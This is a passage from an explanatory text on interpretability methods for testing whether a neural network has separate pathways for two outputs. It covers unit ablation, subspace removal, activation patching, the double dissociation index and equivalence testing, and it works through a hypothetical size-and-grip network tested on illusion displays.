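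*From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026), a preprint on reading documents, found a similar mixture of sharing and specialisation among the heads that matter for reading text, tables and formulas. Further training on reading increased the number of heads that mattered for all three tasks from 12 to 14 and the number that mattered for only one from six to eight. The number that mattered for exactly two fell from nine to five.

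The same preprint shows that a group of heads can appear more or less important depending on its size. Qwen3-VL's text-reading error was 0.012 before ablation, where zero is a perfect transcription. Ablating the ten most important heads raised it to 0.028, which alone would be little sign of specialisation, but ablating the top 20 raised it to 0.409. Ablating 20 random heads from the same layers gave an average error of 0.020.

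The closest recent counterpart to the face lesions comes from Topo-Omni, a model that handles several kinds of input and arranges its units on a sheet. A preprint, *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026), reports that suppressing the top 10% of face-selective units in the vision encoder reduced face identification almost to zero, while largely preserving accuracy for bodies, scenes and objects. Pushing 15% of the face-selective units towards their "face" direction made the model report faces in nearly all images. Together, the two interventions show that these units influence the model's answers rather than merely correlating with faces. However, the model was designed to have an orderly layout of units, so its specialisation did not come only from learning to recognise things.

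Designers can also encourage specialisation through the training objective. The preprint *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) added training losses that reward a match between an image region and the attention directed at it. Different heads specialised in different regions, which improved performance on tasks such as finding several objects in one image. These heads divide the image by location, but a size judgement and a grip width for the same object would still concern the same region.

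### Early and late separation

The studies locate separation at different depths, partly because they compare different things.

| Study | What it compares | Evidence | Where the separation appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scholte and colleagues, related tasks | Specific and general class of one object | Random changes to one unit at a time | Little separation in layers 2 to 5 |
| Scholte and colleagues, unrelated tasks | Object and letters in one image | Random changes to one unit at a time | Partly in layer 1, with some shared units in every layer |
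| Dobs and colleagues | Recognition of faces and objects | Lesions of the units that matter most to each task | Weak in early layers, stronger in later ones |
| Prince and colleagues | Recognition of categories related to faces, bodies, scenes and words | Lesions of units that prefer each kind of image | Selective units in every layer, more common in later ones |
| Zhang and colleagues | Information about objects and locations | Clustering and decoding | Between components of the same attention layers |

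None of these five comparisons included an illusion. In related work, *Behavioral signatures of face perception emerge in deep neural networks* (Dobs, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) reports many classic features of human face perception in convolutional networks trained on faces. This shows that training for a task can produce human-like behaviour, but comparing separately trained networks does not reveal how one network divides its units between tasks.

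Face pareidolia, seeing a face in an object such as an electrical socket, is closer to an illusion. *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks* reports this effect in networks trained to recognise faces and objects, including the kind in which Dobs and colleagues found separable units. Researchers can therefore study an illusion-like error in a kind of network whose internal specialisation they have already tested with lesions.

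Silencing the face units while the network processes these images could show whether the error depends on those units. But the network outputs one answer from a single list of people and objects, so face answers compete with object answers. It does not give two independent responses to the same property of the target, as a person does when judging a disc's size and then grasping it.

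## How do interventions inside a network test for separate pathways?

Suppose a network returns both a size judgement and a grip width for the same target. To test whether these outputs have separate pathways, a researcher can alter the activity in one layer, let the later layers run as usual, and measure both outputs. The researcher can silence chosen units, remove a subspace of the activity, or replace some of the activity with activity from another image.

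### Silencing units

The researcher first finds which units in a layer matter most for each output. They then silence the size-judgement units and test both outputs on new images. After restoring those units, they do the same with the grip units. Fixing a unit's activity at its average over many images is often milder than fixing it at zero, because some units are never near zero in normal use.

If the pathways are separate, silencing the first group of units should disrupt only the size judgement, and silencing the second should disrupt only the grip, when both tasks use the same images. The lesions of face and object units did not meet this standard because the two tasks used different images. Silencing random groups of units with similarly strong activity should not have these selective effects.

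An output counts as spared only if it still varies with the target's real size. If the network gave the same grip width for every target after silencing, its average error might be small, but the grip would no longer depend on the image. Comparing the slope of each output against real size before and after silencing helps detect this.

### Removing a subspace

To remove a single direction v of length 1 from the activity h, the researcher calculates

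h′ = h − (v · h) v.

Removing a direction v sets the activity along v to zero and leaves the activity in all perpendicular directions unchanged. In the earlier example with outputs A = h₁ + h₂ and B = h₁ − h₂, removing v = (1, 1)/√2 sets A to zero and leaves B unchanged.

Separate pathways should again give selective effects in both directions. Finding these effects at the last shared layer is weak evidence of separate pathways, as explained earlier, so the researcher should repeat the test at earlier layers. The earliest layer where both removals stay selective across many images is an estimate of where the pathways diverge.

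### Activation patching

In activation patching, the researcher replaces activity instead of deleting it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) explain the steps in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, using a language model that can recall where landmarks are. They run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activity of one component. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's activity with the stored activity. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling the location.

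To patch only one direction, the researcher uses

h′ = h + (v · h_source − v · h) v,

where h_source is the stored activity and h is the activity in the second run.

Two plain targets of different sizes are better than an illusion figure for testing whether two outputs are separate, because replacing the whole layer's activity should change both outputs. If the grip resists the illusion, patching in activity from the illusion figure may leave the grip unchanged even at a place that the grip depends on. With plain targets, activity from an image of a target 33 pixels wide could be patched into the network as it processes a target 30 pixels wide. The evidence would favour separate pathways if patching one subspace raised only the size judgement to its value for 33 pixels, and patching another raised only the grip.

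Illusion figures are useful for finding where the error enters, which is a different question from whether pathways are separate. For this purpose, Ranka and Chopra copied a network's activity on colour illusions into its processing of matching images and found no change in the output.

### Units, rotations and general linear maps

Researchers rarely know in advance which subspaces to remove. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in the preprint *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, describe a way to learn them. They transform a layer's activity h with a square matrix Q:

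z = Qh = [z_A, z_B, z_res].

The block z_A should serve function A and z_B function B, while z_res holds everything else. Setting z_A to zero and converting the result back to the original units with Q⁻¹ removes A's subspace.

The matrix can take three forms, each more flexible than the last. A permutation only reorders the units, so z_A is a group of whole units. An orthogonal matrix (QᵀQ = I) rotates the activity and preserves distances and angles. A general invertible matrix can also stretch and shear the activity, so the directions for A and B need not be perpendicular. The researchers limit its condition number, the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest. If only the last two forms produce a double dissociation, the functions have separate subspaces but not separate units.

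For networks that perform known tasks, the researchers keep the network fixed and train Q together with two linear readouts, f_A and f_B. The training minimises

L = L_task(f_A(z_A), y_A) + L_task(f_B(z_B), y_B) + λL_reg,

where y_A and y_B are the correct answers, L_task measures the error, and λL_reg keeps Q close to the chosen form. This rewards each subspace for containing enough information for its own task, but does not penalise z_A for also containing information about task B. Only ablation can show whether removing z_A spares task B.

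### The double dissociation index

Saha and colleagues score the ablations with a double dissociation index (DDI). Let s_A and s_B be the drops in accuracy on each task when they remove its own subspace, and c_A and c_B the drops when they remove the other task's subspace. Then

DDI = max(min(s_A, s_B) − max(c_A, c_B), 0).

The index compares the smaller intended effect with the larger side effect, so a single dissociation scores zero.

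One experiment used recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves at each time step. Each network had 256 units and received noisy evidence about motion and colour together, plus a signal indicating which of the two to report.

| Subspace removed | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Everything else | 72.4% | 72.0% |

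The intended drops are 0.364 and 0.314, and the side effects are 0.036 and 0.026. The index is therefore 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on this task, so the index can hardly exceed 0.37, although Saha and colleagues describe perfect dissociations as approaching 1. The score of 0.278 is about three-quarters of the 0.37 maximum. Because this maximum depends on the chance level, indices from tasks with different chance levels are hard to compare.

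The main experiment used networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks, which included responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. Some networks had softplus units, which smoothly turn negative inputs into values near zero, and others had tanh units, which squash every input to between −1 and 1. Earlier researchers had found groups of specialised units in softplus networks but not in tanh networks.

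| Components removed | DDI with softplus units | DDI with tanh units |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal subspaces | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| General linear subspaces | 0.70 | 0.47 |

For the first row, the researchers chose units whose activity varied more in one task than in the other. Training a permutation to find better groups raised the index for tanh networks only to 0.08. A researcher who tested only individual units would therefore have missed the separation in the tanh networks.

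The two tasks in this comparison used different trials, and the network received a signal identifying the task. The separation may therefore reflect different inputs, as with the lesions of face and object units. The motion and colour experiment is closer to an illusion test because both kinds of evidence were present on every trial, although the network still gave only one answer per trial. In that experiment, units and rotations gave an index near zero, and only general linear subspaces gave a clear double dissociation.

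### The vision result

Saha and colleagues also looked for separate subspaces for content and style in vision networks. They took 800 photographs and redrew each in 800 artistic styles. They then trained Q to make images of the same scene similar in the content subspace and images in the same style similar in the style subspace. For the content subspace, the loss for one image is

L_A = −log[exp(s⁺/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ⁻/τ)],

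where s⁺ is the image's similarity to another version of the same scene, each sⱼ⁻ is its similarity to a different image, and τ is a constant. The style loss has the same form.

The researchers tested the subspaces by finding each test image's 99 nearest neighbours in each subspace and counting how many shared its content or its style. Each image had 99 possible matches for content and 99 for style. In Swin-Base, a vision transformer, neighbours in the style subspace shared the image's style 16.1 times as often as neighbours in the content subspace did. The corresponding ratio for content was 5.3. With permutations, both ratios were close to 1, so the separation did not follow individual units. Most other networks gave similar results, but the ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, showed little separation.

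Retrieval shows what information a subspace contains, not whether the network uses it. In each of the motion and colour networks, one direction predicted the strength of the motion evidence well (R² = 0.77) and another did the same for colour (R² = 0.76), but removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that the vision subspaces still need a behavioural test, such as removing the content subspace to see whether this impairs object recognition but not texture judgements. They also took the activity from the second-to-last layer, so their main result gives little evidence about how early any separation begins.

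### Finding a separation or creating one

A flexible transformation can produce a dissociation even when two outputs are nearly identical. The earlier size and grip heads were

J = 0.55h₁ + 0.45h₂ and G = 0.505h₁ + 0.495h₂.

No rotation separates J and G well, because their weights point in almost the same direction. Suppose Q instead uses J and G themselves as the new coordinates. If both units have an activity of 30, then J and G are both 30. Setting J to zero and converting back gives activities of about −300 and 367. This keeps G at 30, but only by pushing both activities to at least ten times their original magnitude. The condition number of this Q is about 22, compared with 1 for any rotation.

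The condition number is therefore worth reporting alongside the index. In tests on Swin-Base with subspaces of different sizes, some of Saha's transformations had condition numbers around 10,000. Most were much lower, and the separation did not depend on one narrow range.

The training procedure for the recurrent networks may also have favoured a dissociation, because the researchers regularly estimated how much each removal harmed its own task and kept the version of Q with the largest effects. The candidates included the starting version, which came from a less flexible form, so we should expect some improvement with flexibility. However, the researchers calculated the final index on new trials, which limits the risk that Q merely fitted chance patterns.

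They ran several controls:

- For each of ten motion and colour networks, they tried 100 random matrices with the same amounts of stretching as the learned one. The average index was 0.0009, compared with 0.261 for the learned matrices.
- They shuffled the correct answers and trained Q again, which gave an average of 0.010.
- They tried to separate pairs of tasks that share much of their computation, such as comparing two stimuli with and without a delay between them. The best index for any such pair was 0.052.

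The random matrices show that stretching alone does not produce the result. Shuffling is a weaker control here because it removes the information needed to find either task, so Q would fail after shuffling even if it were flexible enough to split a shared computation. The overlapping tasks are the most informative control because Q was trained on real answers and still could not separate the tasks.

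A stronger control would use networks with known structure. One network could force both outputs through a narrow shared stage, and another could compute them in unconnected trunks. A fixed rotation could hide the division in the second network from any analysis of single units. The method should find a double dissociation in the second network and none at the shared stage of the first. If it also found one at the shared stage, a positive result in an ordinary network would be weak evidence for separate pathways.

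Untrained networks provide another check. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently flexible non-linear transformation can match any network to any algorithm. On a task about names in sentences, such transformations perfectly matched an algorithm to language models that had random weights and could not do the task. Saha's transformations are linear, so the proof does not apply to them. But if Q separated content and style equally well in an untrained vision network, the separation could not be evidence of what training had produced. This control suits the retrieval test better than the ablation test, because an untrained network has little accuracy to lose.

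### Compensation after damage

Ablation can make a component look less important than it is, because later components may partly make up for its loss. Rushing and Nanda found this when ablating some attention heads in language models, and the amount of compensation varied between inputs (cited in Hu, Jiang and colleagues' 2026 preprint, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*).

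A backup component could create a false dissociation between the size judgement and the grip. Suppose both outputs normally depend on the same component, but only the grip has a backup. Ablating the shared component would then disrupt only the size judgement. To measure that component's direct effect on each output, a researcher can hold the later components at their activity from a run without the ablation. Ablating the shared component and its suspected backup together would show whether the grip depends on at least one of them.

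Ablation alone may also lead to the opposite error, exaggerating a component's importance. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which temporarily silencing a brain region disrupted singing at once, while permanent damage to the same region caused problems that later disappeared. The sudden silencing had disturbed other circuits that could work without the region once they had recovered. Ablating part of a trained network resembles the sudden silencing. Retraining the network afterwards gives it a chance to recover, but may hide a role that the ablated component normally plays.

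### Activity outside the normal range

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that a patch can produce an unnatural combination of values even when each value is natural. Suppose the activity of two units always lies within a circle of radius 1 centred at (0, 0), and two images produce (1, 0) and (0, 1). Combining the first unit's value from the first image with the second unit's value from the second image gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from its centre. Swapping single units will eventually cause this problem unless the natural activity fills a box aligned with the units. Grant and colleagues also found unnatural activity after three common kinds of intervention in language models.

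Some departures from natural activity are harmless because they don't affect later layers, but others activate routes that the network never normally uses. Whether a departure matters depends on the claim being tested. In a network that outputs a size judgement and a grip, unnatural activity might change only the size judgement, which would look like a selective effect on a normal pathway.

One way to detect the problem is to measure how far the altered activity is from the usual range. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score language models' answers, uses the Mahalanobis distance:

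D = √[(a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)].

Here a is the altered activity, μ is the average natural activity, and Σ describes how the units vary together. By default, the library flags activity with D above 2, which is too strict for a large layer. If the natural activity of 100 units follows a normal distribution, D is typically about 10. It would be safer to set the limit from natural activity on images the researcher did not use to estimate μ and Σ.

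Grant and colleagues also tried to prevent the problem by adding a training penalty for altered activity that departs from natural activity. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, this reduced the departures without making the intervention less accurate. They present it as a first step toward a solution.

### Misleading subspace patches

Makelov and colleagues show how a patch can activate an idle route in a network with three units. For an input x, the activity is h = (x, 0, x) and the output is

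y = 2h₂ + h₃ = x.

The first unit follows the input but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third carries the input to the output.

Patching along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 changes the activity from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output from 1 to 5. The direction appears to carry the input to the output, although neither of its units normally does so. The first unit differs between the two runs, and patching along v uses that difference to activate the second unit.

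Let B = h₃ be a second output, so that both outputs normally depend only on the third unit. The patch changes y from 1 to 5 but leaves B at 1. Removing v is just as misleading, because it changes the activity to (0.5, −0.5, 1), which reduces y to 0 and again leaves B at 1. By adding another unused copy of the input and an idle unit that affects only B, we could create a second direction that changes B but not y. The two directions would then give a perfect double dissociation, which would suggest separate pathways even though both outputs normally depend on the same unit.

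Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model. The model had to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave something to", where the correct answer is Mary, the name that has appeared only once. The researchers trained a direction to carry information about the order of the names, first in an intermediate layer that earlier work had found unimportant for this task, and then in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. They measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of 100% removes the preference, and a larger one reverses it.

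| Patch | Intermediate layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| All activity | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the intermediate layer, replacing the activity along one direction had a large effect, although replacing all the activity did not. Removing the part of the direction that could not influence later processing eliminated most of that effect. In the residual stream, the effect remained after the same test.

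Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this test can also reject a genuine direction. In the three-unit network, the third unit carries the input. Patching that unit's value from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 changes the output to 5. After removing the disconnected part of the unit's direction, they calculate an output of only 1.8.

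That calculation leaves the shortened direction at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, the output is 5 again. But the misleading direction also gives 5 after rescaling, and without rescaling it gives 2.6, which is better than the genuine direction's result. The test therefore fails in this small network with or without rescaling. The network has a single output, so only one direction in the layer can affect that output, and removing the disconnected part leaves both candidates pointing the same way. GPT-2's layers have many more directions that affect the output, so the test may be more informative there.

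Wu and colleagues also doubt that the direction in the intermediate layer was worth explaining. Patching it changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that counting changed answers is too strict a measure, because three components that each removed half of the preference could together reverse it. Wu and colleagues reply that a 50% reduction can be tiny in absolute terms. If the probability of the correct name fell from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference would fall by about half but the answer would stay the same.

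In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues argue that researchers should train each direction on many examples and test it on new ones, since a direction that fits one pair may not work for any other.

Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and think such directions reflect how networks really work. It matters more for the question of separate pathways whether the network uses the route on ordinary images than what the route is called, because a route that is inactive on all of them does not explain the network's usual outputs. Replacing the whole layer and checking whether each part of the direction normally varies can help identify an inactive route.

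### Unequal difficulty

The same damage may disrupt one output more because its task is harder or its scoring is stricter. Errors too small to change which of two circles a network labels as larger can still put its grip width outside a one-pixel tolerance.

Difficulty is unlikely to explain the results in Saha's motion and colour networks. Accuracy was 87.2% on both tasks before any damage, and removing the residual subspace reduced it to about 72% on both, so neither task was much more fragile than the other. For size and grip, a researcher could gradually add noise to a whole layer and measure how quickly each output gets worse. An ablation would count as selective only if it affected one output clearly more than the outputs' general difference in sensitivity to noise would predict.

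### From causal effects to a mechanism

A selective ablation shows that an output depends on a component, but not what the component does. Hu and colleagues set out principles for moving from such results to an explanation of a mechanism. A study may address only some of these principles, in any order.

They start with measurement, because the choice of patch or score can change the result. They then recommend treating the kind of component that matters as a hypothesis to test. If single units seem to explain an output, the researcher should also test subspaces, and vice versa, because the two gave opposite answers in Saha's tanh networks. If a decoder can read some information from a component, the researcher still has to change that information and check whether later processing changes as expected.

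The next requirement is to state the component's role precisely enough to test it. If a component adjusts the size judgement for the target's surroundings, removing it should reduce the illusion effect but leave the response slope for plain targets unchanged. If the slope also falls, the component probably does something more general. Hu and colleagues recommend predicting where and when an intervention should have an effect, and which quantities should stay the same.

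To establish a mechanism, a researcher must know how the parts' roles depend on each other, even if each role has been well tested. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment on mice that had to remember a planned movement during a delay. Neurons in both halves of a motor area were active during the delay. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity quickly recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the delay ended. The two halves could therefore maintain the plan separately, but one could also restore the other, which silencing only one half would not have revealed.

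For the size and grip network, this means measuring the activity of internal components as well as the two outputs. If changing a size component also changes the activity of a grip component, the size component may be sending it information, even if the grip output stays accurate on the test images. The researcher could then block the connection between them and repeat the change. If the grip component's activity no longer changes, the connection carries the effect, and the two components are not independent.

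Hu and colleagues also recommend checking which parts of an explanation hold in other copies of the network and under other conditions. If the units differ between copies but the relations between their roles stay the same, the researcher should describe the pathways by those relations rather than by listing units.

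## How should a behavioural test for separate pathways be designed?

Researchers can test a network's outputs without choosing a layer or a kind of component, so a behavioural test usually comes before any intervention. How much they learn depends on choices they make before seeing the results. The hypothetical study below illustrates those choices. All numbers about its networks are invented, and numbers from published work appear with their source.

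The network takes an image of a disc and has two output heads. One estimates the disc's size and the other estimates how wide a gripper should open to grasp it, both in pixels. The heads share a trunk of eight layers, and the researcher wants to know whether training has produced separate pathways for the two outputs by layer 4. The training images show discs among other objects but include no Ebbinghaus figures, because the network could learn from them to ignore the surrounding circles.

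The test displays show discs 28 to 32 pixels wide, surrounded by large or small circles. Control images rearrange the same circles. The illusion effect is the network's output with small circles minus its output with large ones. The researcher trains 20 copies of the network from different random starting weights and averages their results.

### The uncertainty of a corrected effect

For the size judgement, the average illusion effect is 1.6 pixels, with a standard error of 0.20. A standard error indicates how far an estimate is likely to be from the true value by chance. The response slope is 0.8, with a standard error of 0.05. Dividing the effect by the slope gives a corrected illusion effect of 1.6 / 0.8 = 2.0 pixels, and an error in either number would make this result wrong.

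Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, gives an approximate formula for this uncertainty. For an effect a, a slope b and their ratio r = a / b, the variance (the square of the standard error) is

Var(r) ≈ r² [Var(a)/a² + Var(b)/b² − 2Cov(a, b)/(ab)].

The covariance, Cov(a, b), is positive if copies with a larger effect also tend to have a steeper slope. If we take the effect and the slope as independent, it is zero, and

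Var(r) ≈ 2.0² × [(0.20/1.6)² + (0.05/0.8)²] ≈ 0.078.

The standard error is the square root of 0.078, or about 0.28, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 1.45 to 2.55 pixels.

Treating the slope as exactly known would give a standard error of 0.20 / 0.8 = 0.25, which is too small. Franz lists the 2001 study by Haffenden, Schiff and Goodale among several that ignored the slope's uncertainty.

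The approximation works well if the slope's standard error is less than a third of the slope. In other cases, a method that Edgar Fieller published in 1940 is safer. It keeps every possible ratio ρ that satisfies

(a − ρb)² / [Var(a) + ρ²Var(b)] ≤ 1.96²,

again with a and b independent. For the size judgement, the interval runs from 1.48 to 2.58, so the two methods nearly agree.

Fieller's method and the other methods give very different intervals when the slope is uncertain. Suppose a gripper hardly responds to size, with a slope of 0.10 and a standard error of 0.06. The true slope could be zero, so the corrected effect could be arbitrarily large, and Fieller's method gives an interval without limits. This is correct because the data barely constrain the ratio. *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) notes that any method that cannot give unlimited intervals may miss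 its intended confidence level by an arbitrarily large amount. In one published data set that Franz reanalysed, Fieller's method gave an upper limit of 498, while the other methods gave limits below 10.

The researcher should divide the average effect by the average slope, not average the ratios from each copy. If three copies each have an effect of 1.6 but their slopes are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.05, their ratios are 2, 2 and 32, which average 12. Dividing the averages gives 2.9. More data may not fix the problem with averaged ratios, because in Franz's simulations their confidence intervals became less accurate when the sample grew from 20 to 500.

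### When an effect is not significant

For the grip, the illusion effect is 0.36 pixels (standard error 0.24) and the slope is 0.90 (standard error 0.05). The corrected effect is 0.40 (standard error 0.27), which is not significantly different from zero (p ≈ 0.14). But the 95% interval runs from −0.13 to 0.93, so the true effect on grip could be almost half the effect on the size judgement. These results are therefore not enough to conclude that the illusion affects the judgement but not the grip.

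In *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) recommend an equivalence test for this situation. The researcher first chooses a range of effects that are too small to matter. They then test two hypotheses, that the true effect is above the top of the range and that it is below the bottom. If they can reject both at the 5% level, they can conclude that any effect is negligible. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the range.

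In the hypothetical study, a single size estimate that fed both outputs equally would give a corrected effect of 2.0 pixels in each. The researcher decides that a grip effect of up to a quarter of this, or ±0.5 pixels, counts as resisting the illusion. The 90% interval for the grip effect runs from −0.04 to 0.84 pixels, so it includes zero and extends beyond 0.5. The results therefore show neither that the illusion affects the grip nor that it leaves the grip almost unchanged.

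The equivalence range should be based on the research question, not the amount of data. *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* describes an equivalence test with a range based on the number of trials and the chosen error rates. Fewer trials widen that range, so a fairly large effect can count as negligible in a small study.

The range determines how many copies are needed. If the true grip effect is zero, the researcher needs a standard error of about 0.17 to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of copies, so this takes about 50 copies instead of 20. If the true effect is 0.2, it takes about 100. These figures assume normal distributions. *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* covers exact calculations.

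The researcher treats the first 20 copies as a pilot and trains 80 new ones. The corrected effect on the size judgement is again 2.0, now with a standard error of 0.14. The effect on the grip is 0.20 with a standard error of 0.135, and its 90% interval, from −0.02 to 0.42, lies within the range.

A claim of dissociation also needs a direct test of the difference between the outputs. Suppose one corrected effect were 0.55 and the other 0.40, both with a standard error of 0.27. Only the first would be significant, but the difference of 0.15 could easily arise by chance.

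### Copies, not images, are the units of replication

Eighty copies tested on 1,000 displays give 80,000 results for each output, but these results are not independent. If the corrected grip effect varies between copies with a standard deviation of 1.2, the standard error of its mean is 1.2 / √80, or about 0.13, however many displays the researcher uses. If the effect also varies between displays with a standard deviation of 0.6, treating every result as independent would give a standard error of about 0.005, nearly 30 times too small.

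The number of networks to test depends on the claim. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* explains that a count of one fixed model's outputs is exact for that model but does not show whether a similarly trained model would behave the same way. A researcher who wants to understand one particular network can therefore study it alone, but a claim about what its design and training generally produce requires testing many networks built and trained the same way.

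Copies of a network can have similar accuracy but work differently. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) trained ten copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting weights. Their accuracy ranged from 84.4% to 85.9%. The researchers then measured the distances between each copy's internal responses to 1,000 images. These distances do not depend on the order of the copy's units. In the last layer they examined, the distances in one copy explained only 44% of the variation in another's. The copies differed about as much as networks trained on entirely different photographs of the same categories. Mehrer and colleagues recommend drawing conclusions from groups of networks.

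Outputs can differ between copies too. *A feature pyramid classifier for Trypanosoma cruzi in smartphone blood smear microscopy* reports scores from 0.916 to 0.961 for five copies of a network that looks for parasites, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The study's main table gives the best copy's score, although the average was 0.934. Illusion effects could vary more, because training rewards accuracy on ordinary images and does not directly control the response to an Ebbinghaus figure.

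Differences between copies are also useful evidence. In the hypothetical study, copies with a larger illusion effect in the size judgement also tend to have a larger effect in the grip (correlation 0.8, 95% interval 0.70 to 0.87). If the two outputs came from separate trunks with independent starting weights, the correlation should be near zero, because chance events in training could strengthen the illusion in one trunk without affecting the other.

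The correlation also makes the comparison between outputs more precise. The corrected effects differ by 1.8 pixels, with a standard error of 0.09. The standard error would be 0.19 if the two effects were independent.

### Adding noise to the input

Within a single copy, the researcher can look for shared processing by adding slight random noise to the image. For each noise pattern, they record how much each output changes from its value for the clean image. Suppose the errors in the size judgement and the grip are

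e_J = s + u and e_G = s + v,

where s arises before the outputs diverge and u and v arise afterwards. If the three parts vary independently, the correlation between the errors is

Var(s) / √{[Var(s) + Var(u)] [Var(s) + Var(v)]}.

If the variance of s is 3 and the variances of u and v are both 1, the correlation is 3/4.

However, even two unconnected networks can make similar errors on the same noisy image. If the noise blurs the disc's edge outwards, both may overestimate its size. To measure this effect, the researcher can correlate the size errors of one copy with the grip errors of another on the same noisy images. Different copies share no components, so any correlation between them comes from the images or from similar training.

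In the study, errors in the size judgement and the grip have an average correlation of 0.75 within a copy of the network and 0.30 between copies. If the two outputs had separate trunks that trained independently, these figures should be about equal, because a network's size judgement would have no more in common with its own grip than with another network's. The difference of 0.45 therefore suggests that the two outputs share components.

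Finding no excess would not show that the outputs have separate components. In the earlier example, A = h₁ + h₂ and B = h₁ − h₂, so both outputs use both units. If noise changes the units independently and by similar amounts, the errors in A and B have little or no correlation, because the positive contribution from h₁ offsets the negative one from h₂.

Claiming that two sets of errors are unrelated also requires an equivalence test. In *Dissociating the relationship between time perception and decisions to delay gratification*, psychologists decided in advance that correlations between −0.15 and 0.15 were negligible. With this range, even an observed correlation of exactly zero is inconclusive with fewer than 122 observations. *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients* reports that the usual test does not keep to its intended error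 rate when both the sample and the range are small. Testing each copy with 1,000 noise patterns takes little computation and removes most of this problem, but the researcher still needs many copies.

### Calibration on networks of known structure

The researcher still doesn't know how often networks with shared processing produce these results. They can find out by running the same tests on networks whose structure they already know.

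Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, show why this is worth doing. They applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers that engineers understand completely. In one experiment, they removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each of three video games still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the remaining transistors seemed necessary for only one game. Someone who did not know the chip might have concluded that it contained a special transistor for Donkey Kong. But the transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, and are not specific to any game.

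Jonas and Kording recommend checking methods on complex man-made systems before trusting them on the brain, but they warn against generalising too freely from a microprocessor to a brain. Reference networks for the hypothetical study should therefore resemble the network under test as closely as possible, with the same training images, outputs and total number of units. *Mapping model units to visual neurons reveals population code for social behaviour* compared four kinds of network in ten runs each, using the same starting weights and order of training examples for corresponding runs. Networks with different wiring cannot have identical starting weights, but they can learn from the same images in the same order.

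The researcher trains 20 networks for each of three designs. In the first, both outputs share the trunk and pass through a narrow final stage. In the second, the trunk splits after layer 4. In the third, the outputs have separate trunks from the first layer. A network shows the dissociation if its corrected illusion effect is at least 0.5 pixels larger for the size judgement than for the grip. It has linked errors if the noise correlation exceeds the correlation between copies by at least 0.2.

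| Design | Shows the dissociation | Shows the dissociation and linked errors |
|---|---|---|
| Shared trunk | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Split halfway | 15 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Separate throughout | 18 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

The dissociation appears in 90% of the separate networks and 60% of the shared ones, so it is only weak evidence of separation. The likelihood ratio, the probability of the result in a separate network divided by its probability in a shared one, is 0.90 / 0.60 = 1.5. If the researcher initially considers the two structures equally likely, the odds of separation rise from 1 to 1.5, a probability of 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.60. The ratio is also uncertain because there are so few networks, with a 95% interval from about 1.0 to 2.2.

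Biscione and colleagues argue that claims about networks need "severe" tests, which a claim would probably fail if it were false. The dissociation is not a severe test of separate pathways, because most shared networks would also show it. Its absence would be more informative, because only 10% of separate networks lack it, compared with 40% of shared ones. That gives a likelihood ratio of 0.25, which would lower the probability of separation from 0.50 to 0.20.

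The researcher could try to strengthen the evidence by multiplying the ratios from several copies. If ten copies all showed the dissociation, the combined ratio would be 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. This assumes that each copy of a shared network has a 60% chance of showing the dissociation. But that chance may be much higher for some shared networks, such as the earlier two-unit example, where the heads' weights always produce it. More copies reduce the uncertainty from random starting weights, but they can't show whether the reference networks are a good match for the network under test.

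Measuring linked errors as well as the dissociation helps more. Half of the shared networks show both, compared with one in 20 of the separate networks. If the network under test shows both, and the researcher started with even odds, the probability that it is shared rises to about 91%. If the researcher also considers a halfway split and starts with equal probabilities for all three designs, the probabilities become 59% for a shared trunk, 35% for a halfway split and 6% for separate trunks. The 6% depends on a single separate network, so the researcher should train more of them before relying on it.

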